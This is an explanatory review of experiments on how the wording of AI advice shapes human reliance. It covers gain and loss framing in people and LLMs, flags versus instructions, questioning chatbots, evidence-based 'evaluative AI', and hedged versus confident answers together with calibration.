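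In the first experiment, 38 students could win or lose money on each trial. The adviser sometimes named the card to pick ("Choose the green card; you will receive a reward") and sometimes the card to avoid ("Choose the blue card; you will incur a loss"). There were only two cards, so both sentences recommended green. Students agreed with the positive advice 78% of the time and with the negative advice 70% of the time (p = 0.007). Their accuracy did not differ significantly (57% with positive advice and 54% with negative).

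When an adviser is right 60% of the time, agreeing with it more often improves accuracy only slightly. If agreement rises by eight percentage points for both right and wrong advice, accuracy should rise by only 1.6 points, which is too small a change to detect with 38 people. Students would have scored about 60% by always following the advice, and with both wordings they scored slightly less than that.

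The second experiment split 39 students (74 according to the abstract) between a gain task, in which correct choices earned money and wrong ones cost nothing, and a loss task, in which wrong choices cost money and correct ones earned nothing. In the gain task, students agreed with positive advice about 14 points more often than with negative advice. In the loss task, the difference was less than one point. Accuracy did not depend on the task or the wording.

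Chang concludes that negative advice has more influence when people face losses. This conclusion is based on a statistical model of how students learned, which estimated how much weight they gave the adviser relative to their own experience. In the loss task, this weight was slightly higher for negative advice, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The students' actual choices showed no such preference. Chang argues that the model may be more sensitive than the agreement rate, but a difference that appears only in a model depends on the model's assumptions about how people learn.

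Grammar could also explain much of the pattern. In the gain task, the positive advice named the card to pick and contained no negation, while the negative advice named the card to avoid and used "not" ("you will not receive a reward"). In the loss task, the positive advice still named the card to pick, but it was the one that contained "not" ("you will not incur loss"). The positive advice was therefore easier to use in two ways in the gain task but in only one way in the loss task. If students followed whichever advice was easier to understand, the wording would matter more in the gain task, as it did. Chang acknowledges that negation may have affected the results.

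The threat of a loss can also change people's willingness to hand a decision over to an AI. Across several studies, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found that participants who earned money for good performance strongly preferred help from a human, even when the AI had proved better at the task. Participants who started with money and lost some of it for poor performance delegated to human and AI assistants at similar rates. The result held for tasks of different complexity and for different sums of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to greater awareness of the situation when money is at risk. However, when the AI is the better performer, people who delegate to both at similar rates still use the AI too little.

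Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub*, found the opposite. Their participants first earned money in a tedious coding task and then chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should make an investment decision for them. In the loss version, they earned €5, received it in cash, and had a 30% chance of losing €3 of it with the algorithm and a 40% chance with the expert. In the gain version, they earned €2 and had a 70% chance of winning another €3 with the algorithm and a 60% chance with the expert.

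In both versions, participants ended up with either €5 or €2, and the algorithm gave them a 70% chance of the €5. The expected payoff was €4.10 with the algorithm and €3.80 with the expert. But participants were less willing to use the algorithm when the choice was framed as a loss.

Attitudes to risk cannot explain this result, because the algorithm offers a better chance of the higher amount and a smaller chance of the lower one. Anyone who prefers more money should choose it in either version, whatever their attitude to risk. Something about the threat of loss must have changed how people felt about leaving the decision to an algorithm. Bizer and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that people avoid algorithms more when a decision has serious consequences.

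It is unclear why the two sets of results conflict. Bizer and colleagues studied a single investment decision with stated probabilities, while Bockstedt and Buckman paid people according to their performance on a task. If loss framing works by making people more attentive, as Bockstedt and Buckman suggest, it may help more when people have a performance record to attend to. Bizer and colleagues also cite a different result from Lin and colleagues (2023), who found that gains and losses affected people's trust in a human's recommendations about risky decisions but not their trust in a computer's. This is closer to the rental experiment, where an AI adviser weakened the effect of an apparent loss.

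*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested how well people tell good AI advice from bad, which the delegation experiments did not. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with an AI giving a second opinion. The researchers offered a bonus for correct answers, deducted pay for incorrect ones, or offered a bonus with a time limit. This pressure improved appropriate reliance on the AI under some conditions and reduced it under others, and explanations sometimes offset the harm. Employers therefore can't count on a threatened loss to make staff use AI advice more carefully.

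### When the user's wording changes the advice

The way a person frames a question can also change the AI's advice. For example, a chatbot may give a patient a different recommendation about an operation if the patient says it has "a 60% chance of success" rather than "a 40% chance of not succeeding".

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLMs on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal or consumer rights. They wrote each decision in gain, loss and neutral wordings at four probabilities of a good outcome, from 20% to 80%, making 2,880 prompts. The gain and loss versions stated complementary probabilities and were otherwise the same. The neutral version also gave the chance of the good outcome, so the main comparison is between gain and loss. Each model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and briefly explain its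 answer.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%, and nearly all the changes involved "uncertain". Loss wording tended to make the advice one step more negative. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain".

Models can give different answers to the same question by chance, so Zhang and colleagues also repeated identical prompts with three of the models. Repeated answers disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% when the wording changed between gain and loss. These prompts were conversational paraphrases, so the effect does not depend on one stiff template.

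All seven models were affected, but to different degrees. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, changed its recommendation in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5 in 33.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22.8%. Qwen3-VL-235B was the least sensitive, at 21.6%.

The wording of the question also changed the explanations. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses on a five-point scale without knowing which wording had produced each response. They rated responses to loss-worded questions higher for how risky the action sounded (3.51 against 3.24) and how firmly the response directed the user (3.55 against 3.23). A user who describes an operation by its failure rate may therefore get an explanation with more emphasis on risk. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether such explanations change what users go on to do.

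Advice that changes with the wording is not always faulty. Sher and McKenzie's experiments suggest that people's choice of words can reveal what they prefer. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a human adviser might reasonably take that into account. Most of the scenarios also had no correct answer, so neither version of the advice was demonstrably better. But a user who leans against an operation may take the model's "no" as an independent opinion, when it is partly a response to the user's own phrasing.

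Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, asked whether more information makes wording matter less. Their models made choices themselves instead of advising a user. The four scenarios were a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage to equipment and a wildfire. Each had the same structure as the disease problem, with a safe option that kept one third of something for certain and a gamble that kept all or none of it. Each model saw every scenario in both gain and loss wording. Before choosing, it either got no cards or could read up to two, three or four of seven cards about matters such as cost, timing and the worst case.

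The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option under loss wording than under gain wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

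Every model showed a large framing effect without cards. When the models could read up to four cards, four of the six had gaps of ten points or less, but GPT-4o-mini's gap grew. Most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario worded in terms of deaths. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps were between zero and three points whenever they had cards. Chandramouli and Gernand note that this scenario resembles a famous textbook problem, which the models may have been trained on, but the explicit mention of deaths could also explain the gap.

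The gaps may have shrunk without the models becoming less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, and the models usually chose to read the cards on reliability and the worst case. With cards, they picked the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so that figure could hardly rise. Anything that led them to pick the safe option more often under loss wording would therefore narrow the gap.

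Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students, who decided how many cards to open. When students had opened no cards or one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. There was no clear difference when they had opened more. But every student saw the outbreak and the reserve fund first, as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, as losses. The comparison cannot show that information protects people from framing, because the gap could reflect the scenarios' subject or order as well as their wording, and students who opened more cards may have differed from the rest in other ways.

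Models that reason before answering may be less affected. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered directly, but they cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026) in which conversational models responded to gain and loss frames in risky choices and reasoning models largely did not. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' study, Qwen3-VL-235B wrote out its reasoning and still changed its recommendation in about a fifth of cases. The tasks may explain some of this difference. A model choosing between two options shows a framing effect only if it switches to the other option, while Zhang and colleagues also counted changes to or from "uncertain".

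Developers can reduce the effect without retraining a model. Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on the three models they had used for the repeated prompts. Telling a model to work out the chances of both success and failure, and to base its advice on them, reduced how often its recommendation changed between framings from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both chances in the prompt reduced this to 6.7%, about as often as answers differed when the same prompt was repeated. These remedies make the advice more consistent but not necessarily better, since a model can give the same poor recommendation under either framing.

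## What changes when the AI describes or asks instead of recommending?

A poor recommendation does less harm when people feel free to reject it. The AI can leave them that freedom by recommending nothing and instead describing the case, asking a question about it or setting out evidence on both sides. This changes more than the wording, because the person now has to draw the conclusion. For example, an emergency dispatcher who reads that a caller may be violent, rather than "call the police", still has to decide how much risk justifies sending officers.

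### Flags instead of instructions

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared instructions with descriptions in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. They also randomly varied the man's race and religion between participants. The same summary described him as either Caucasian or African-American, and either indicated that he was Muslim or did not mention religion.

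One group decided without an AI. The other four got advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Two of them had a biased version, which suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and two had a version that treated all the men alike. The bias took only 2,000 short training sentences to produce. In each pair, one group read instructions, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", and the other saw flags, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". It matters little here that GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, because participants read a fixed sentence and never conversed with it.

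Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 40% chance has odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. An odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If participants called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they did so for 50% of African-American men.

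The table shows how the man's identity affected the odds that participants called the police.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American against Caucasian | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American against Caucasian | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
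| Non-experts: Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. Participants who had shown no bias on their own treated the men unequally when the biased model told them what to do, and clinical experience did not prevent this. With biased flags, the gaps were small or slightly reversed.

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. However, they analysed each group separately, so they did not test whether the gaps differed between instructions and flags. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the religious gap was smaller with flags, among both clinicians (p ≈ 0.03) and non-experts (p ≈ 0.003). The evidence is weaker for the racial gap (p ≈ 0.25 for clinicians and p ≈ 0.07 for non-experts). Participants may also have been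 less impartial at the start than they seemed. The summaries mentioned race and religion openly, and the researchers note that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed more prejudice.

Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, which was a drawback. The next table shows how much the odds of calling the police rose when the AI suggested it by saying so or by showing a flag.

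| Participants | Unbiased instructions | Unbiased flags | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 1.18 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises that to 54%, and a ratio of 1.57 raises it to only 40%. Neither model's flags had a significant effect on non-experts, who seem to have avoided the bias by ignoring both the biased and the unbiased model.

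Clinicians were more selective, following the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model, which favoured the police more often overall, may have raised more alarms than clinicians found reasonable. The experiment does not show whether clinicians made worse decisions by following the unbiased model less, because it measured whether people treated the men equally, not whether they sent the right help, and an unbiased model can still often be wrong.

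The two styles differed in content as well as wording. When the model favoured medical help, participants in the instruction groups read a recommendation to send it, but those in the flag groups saw no message. The odds ratios for instructions therefore compare a push towards the police with a push towards medical help, while those for flags compare a push towards the police with no message.

If every message, in either style, changed the odds by a factor of 1.66, instructions would produce a ratio of 1.66 × 1.66, or about 2.75, and flags a ratio of 1.66. The clinicians' actual ratios with the unbiased model were 2.74 for instructions and 1.57 for flags, so the lack of a message when nothing is flagged could by itself explain nearly all of that drop.

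It explains the results for the biased model less well. By the same reasoning, biased flags should have produced ratios of about 1.68 among clinicians and 1.95 among non-experts. Both are well above the upper limits of the confidence intervals for the observed ratios, 1.33 and 1.43. The descriptive wording therefore probably did reduce the biased model's influence, though by less than the raw comparison suggests. A cleaner experiment would show a message such as "no sign of violence" on the calls without a flag.

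### Questions instead of explanations

An AI that finds a mistake in an argument can point it out or ask a question that leads the user to find it. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested both approaches with 204 people, who judged whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. The study compared causal explanations of why a statement was or wasn't valid with questions built from the same kind of information, and with no feedback. The AI was always correct.

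Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces one of the statements. The statement is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the evidence given is that a British equality bill of 2010 was repealed. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill in Britain means that other government actions must also fail. A causal explanation would make the same point as an assertion, for example that the argument is invalid because one failed bill does not show what other measures could achieve.

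People recognised flawed statements significantly more often with the questions than with the explanations or no feedback. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!*, a short magazine summary, gives figures for only one statement. It blamed violent video games for aggression because one player had stabbed another after losing a match. Half the participants accepted this reasoning. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player means anyone who plays such games will be aggressive, 70% spotted the flaw. The summary does not make clear whether the 50% figure comes from people who read an explanation or people who got no feedback, and one statement may not be typical of the whole set.

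The advantage of questions over explanations is surprising, because participants could have done perfectly by believing everything the AI told them. Many evidently did not, so the questions seem to have reduced underreliance. But the AI was always right, so the experiment cannot show whether questions also protect people from an AI that is wrong. A question based on a mistaken judgement could make people doubt a good argument.

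Participants may also have become more sceptical in general, which could explain part of the result. The reported gain is in accuracy on flawed statements, and people who doubt every statement more will catch more flaws but also reject more sound arguments. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a project page about the same research, reports that questions made participants keener to check other sources before making up their minds. That may be sensible caution, but it could also reflect more doubt in general.

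It is also unclear whether the question form itself caused the improvement. According to the project page, the comparison system gave recommendations along with its explanations, whereas the question about the equality bill came without a verdict. Leaving out the verdict may have helped by itself. But anyone who hears "does it follow that...?" can guess that the answer is no. Sher and McKenzie's account of information leakage would predict this, because people seldom ask such a question about an argument they find convincing. A leading question may therefore still convey the AI's opinion, only less directly.

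Newer systems use LLMs to ask such questions in conversation. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth et al., 2026) describes a writing tool with two versions. One is a chatbot that asks writers questions to help them find and repair logical errors, and the other highlights the errors without dialogue. The tool correctly judged whether an argument was valid 87% of the time. The designers have so far tried it with people only in a small pilot, which cannot show how writers respond to questions based on the tool's wrong judgements.

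In a live conversation, a user with a bad argument could also talk a questioning chatbot out of a correct objection, and might then leave more confident than before. This can't happen with a fixed question. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) uses a questioning chatbot to teach people about faulty arguments, and its questionnaires ask participants how often the chatbot changed its stance and which of two chatbots was easier to persuade. Because measures against overreliance can backfire, Microsoft advises testing them with a system's real users.

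### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller made a broader case against recommendations in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argued that an AI that gives an answer and then justifies it leaves the user evaluating the answer instead of the problem. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the user starts with a hypothesis and asks the system for evidence for and against it, or for evidence that favours it over a rival. The system can filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to name the best one. A doctor who suspects that a mole is harmless could ask what in the image supports that view and what counts against it, then ask the same about melanoma.

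Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind on a statistical measure called weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that evidence e gives to hypothesis h is

weight = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)].

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose an irregular border is three times as common in melanomas as in harmless moles, and an even colour is half as common. The border then has a weight of log 3, or 1.10, for melanoma, and the colour has a weight of log 0.5, or −0.69. If the two features occur independently in each kind of mole, their weights add up to 0.41, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by 1.5. A doctor who knew how common melanoma was could work out the AI's verdict by adding up all the weights, but would have to do that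 part of the reasoning without the system.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this system than with either recommendations or explanations without a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less, which slightly increased underreliance compared with recommendations.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Participants had to choose to see the evidence and made little use of it, which may explain the null result. Many students in the rental-price experiment likewise never asked for an explanation. Miller wanted users to decide what to look at and when, but this also allows them to skip the evidence entirely.

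*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with LLM-based assistants and more realistic errors. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal posts and say why they are illegal, but few users know enough law to do this well. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a simulated feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, on subjects such as hate speech or drug sales. Participants had to report the illegal posts under the right provision of German criminal law.

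One third of the participants worked without an AI. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason for it. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both AI groups, the AI's advice was correct on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

| Measure | One suggested provision | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
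| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Giving arguments for and against instead of a single suggestion produced a large gain of 28 points when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the loss of 4.7 points was not significant, but the researchers could not rule out a meaningful loss. Taking the percentages at face value, arguments for and against give better overall accuracy if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. If it is right 70% of the time, people would choose the right provision in 79.6% of cases with the arguments and 74.5% with a single suggestion. If it is right 90% of the time, the single suggestion would do slightly better, at 82.6% compared with 81.2% for the arguments. These estimates assume that people would behave the same way whatever the AI's error rate, though they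 might trust a frequently wrong assistant less as they gained experience with it.

The benefit depended on the type of error. Some errors were near misses, such as suggesting the provision on incitement for a post that was hate speech. In others, the suggested provision was related but too broad, or irrelevant to the post. The paper reports that arguments for and against multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 11, but this applies only to near misses. Across all errors, the percentages in the table imply an odds ratio of about 3.3. For irrelevant provisions, the fitted model implies a ratio slightly below 1, although the text describes an advantage for every type of error. People already rejected irrelevant suggestions fairly often, so the arguments had less room to improve their answers.

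Choosing the right provision did not lead to better reports in other respects. Two trained coders rated the reasons participants wrote and found no reliable difference between the three groups. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 92% of people who saw arguments for and against chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference was not significant, and there is no sign that weighing arguments made people more moderate. The main accuracy tests compared only the two AI groups, so they do not show that either group did better than people working alone.

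As with the flags, the comparison involves more than wording. The single suggestion was already highlighted on the screen, which makes it easy to accept without reading the reason. On the posts where the AI was wrong, Sekwenz and colleagues also gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than the competing provisions, some of which had only minimal or placeholder text. Most people still found the right answer, but an assistant that argues strongly for one option and weakly for the others is steering its user, even if it never recommends one.

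### The value judgements in a description

A similar problem affects any system that only describes. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that a decision made with an AI should reflect the person's own value judgements if it is still to belong to that person. A recruiter who follows an AI's ranking of candidates without knowing how it weighed experience against diversity has let someone else's values shape the choice. An AI that only supplied facts about the candidates would seem to avoid this, because the recruiter would do all the weighing.

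Zeiser argues that describing instead of recommending avoids only part of the problem. Before a system can report any fact, its developers have to decide what it should detect, which data to train it on and what counts as fair performance. Zeiser gives the example of commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs and made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin, largely because of unrepresentative training data. Any correction involves a value judgment, because someone has to decide which groups the data should represent and how well.

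The hotline experiment offers an example too. A flag for risk of violence looks like a plain fact, but someone chose to flag violence and not, say, the danger that a visit from the police would pose to the patient. Someone also had to choose how likely violence must be before the flag appears. Let p be the probability of violence, M the harm of missing a violent case and F the harm of a false alarm. A flag then does more good than harm on average if p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, which means

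p > F / (F + M).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the flag should appear whenever the probability is above 10%. If the two are equally bad, it should appear only above 50%. A dispatcher who sees the flag does not see which threshold was chosen, and might have chosen a different one.

Showing the probability would let the dispatcher choose the threshold for acting. But an organisation can easily turn a description back into an instruction. Adam and colleagues point out that some courts' tools convert risk scores into recommended actions for pretrial release decisions. A hospital would do the same if it required staff to call security for every score above 30%, even if the screen showed only the score.

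A flag still differs from an order. In the hotline experiment, the biased model's judgements affected decisions much less when they came as flags. Zeiser also accepts that people can't avoid relying on other people's value judgements, as a doctor does when using published research. She treats ownership of a decision as a matter of degree. The practical remedies are to make a system's values clear enough for users to endorse or reject, and to let users adjust the system to their own values. For example, dispatchers could set the flag's threshold themselves, although the probabilities behind it would still depend on the developers' choice of data.

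## How do hedged and confident wordings change reliance?

A dispatcher who sees a probability beside a flag knows how sure the system is about that call. An LLM can express its confidence in words, by opening an answer with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." or with a claim to be certain. A hedge can single out the answers that most need checking, which a general warning or an overall error rate can't do because it applies to every answer equally.

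A hedge that reflects real uncertainty gives people new information, so its influence is not purely a framing effect. Researchers can isolate the effect of the wording by attaching hedges to answers at random or by hiding the answers.

### From "maybe" to "certain"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people to name the capitals of countries such as Palau, which few of them were likely to know. Participants saw the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, but not the answer, and decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude had produced the opening phrases.

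| Opening words | Share who relied on the AI |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for 4%, so small differences between neighbouring phrases mean little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

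People relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", 86% of the time, almost as often as on confident ones (89%) and far more often than on hedged ones (10%). A model that never expresses uncertainty therefore sounds about as sure as one that claims to be certain.

Developers also can't assume that a phrase such as "I believe" will produce the same level of reliance in every system. A follow-up paper, *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), found that people relied less on answers with moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's", when the AI usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure.

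### Hedges on medical answers

Outside such experiments, people see the answer as well as the opening words, and can often check it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no AI. The others saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, with links. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

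One of these groups saw only plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The table shows how often each group's final answers matched the AI's and how often they were right. The group without an AI never saw the AI's answers, so its agreement rate shows how often people would have matched them anyway.

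| Group | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges shifted both in the same directions, but not significantly. Participants' comments suggest why the two might differ. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting sources.

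However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group reverses the pattern. Impersonal hedges significantly lowered agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the drop with first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

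The first-person group was more accurate than the group with plain answers even when the AI didn't hedge. Its members were right 73.6% of the time in those cases and 75.7% of the time when the AI hedged, compared with 63.9% for the group with plain answers. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer, although the groups could also have differed by chance.

In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong.

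| AI's answer | Hedge | Accuracy without hedge | Accuracy with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | First-person | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Wrong | Impersonal | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Right | First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| Right | Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Both hedges reduced overreliance by more than they increased underreliance. But they only partly undid the harm of the AI's wrong answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw a hedge were still less accurate than people without an AI, who were right 64.7% of the time.

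Random hedges helped even though they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, apparently because they led people to turn to other sources. In the first-person group, 34% of participants' answers drew on their own internet search when the AI hedged, compared with 23% when it didn't. Searching worked well for these questions, as the high accuracy of the group without an AI shows.

### When a hedge improves decisions

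A simple calculation shows when a hedge should help. Suppose it leads someone to set the AI's answer aside. Let q be the probability that the hedged answer is right, and s the probability that the person will be right without it. The expected change in accuracy is then

s − q,

so the hedge helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the AI's hedged answer.

If an AI hedges every answer, or hedges at random, its hedged answers are right as often as its answers overall. Such hedges make people rely less on both correct and incorrect answers, and they help only if people would do better without the AI. This was true in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was right half the time and people working alone were right about three-quarters of the time. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same random hedges would have made people less accurate.

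Hedges are much more useful when they track the chance of error than when they appear on every answer. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user accepts every unhedged answer but rejects half of the hedged ones. The user can't check the answers, so rejecting one means choosing the opposite. If the AI hedges on all 100 answers, the user loses 40 right answers and avoids 10 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. If it hedges on only 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, the user loses 2.5 right answers on average and avoids 7.5 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 85%.

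A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right, it is 15 points too confident in the first set and perfectly calibrated in the second. Its expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of answers, which is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

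People can't tell which answers to doubt from good calibration alone. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. For hedges to be useful, the model's confidence must also tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which is called discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

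Zhou and colleagues tested the value of accurate hedges by extending their game about capitals. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin always sounded confident about right answers and unsure about wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time.

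Another group got five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Its members chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time in the remaining 30, although Marvin's wording was accurate again. In a third group, Marvin instead hedged on five right answers. These participants chose correctly only 66% of the time at first, but 98% of the time once the hedges were accurate. A few confident errors therefore lowered accuracy for longer than a few unnecessary hedges did. All these scores may be too high, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who were not trying.

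### What people infer from an explanation

The probability an LLM assigns to its chosen answer is one source of information about its reliability that often does not reach the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with the confidence people inferred from the model's explanation. Three older models answered multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

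People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates were less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. Their estimates were also only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The explanations failed to convey most of the information in the models' internal confidence about which answers to doubt.

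A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began "I am not sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answer rose with each step in stated certainty, and also with the length of the explanation. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions contained only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words.

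The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, and the statistical test supported no difference between the two. A longer explanation therefore works rather like a more confident one, since it makes the answer more believable whether or not it is right. A developer who adds detail to make a system more transparent could accidentally increase overreliance.

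Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalysed only the cases in which people had happened to see a matching explanation, rather than running a new experiment. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the usual explanations, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and across these experiments people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time (s), while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time (q). An accurate hedge can alert people to a doubtful answer, but they benefit only if they have a better source or can postpone the decision.

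### One score for an answer or one for each claim

A long answer can contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others, and a single hedge does not show people which ones to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed signals work better. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were correct. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words, darker where uncertainty was greater.

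| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Answers with a link clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | No significant change |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | No significant change |

Shading the uncertain words significantly increased agreement with the AI, but accuracy did not improve. There was no sign that agreement rose mainly when the AI was right. This fits the earlier formula for team accuracy, in which an equal rise in agreement with right and wrong advice leaves accuracy unchanged if the AI is right half the time.

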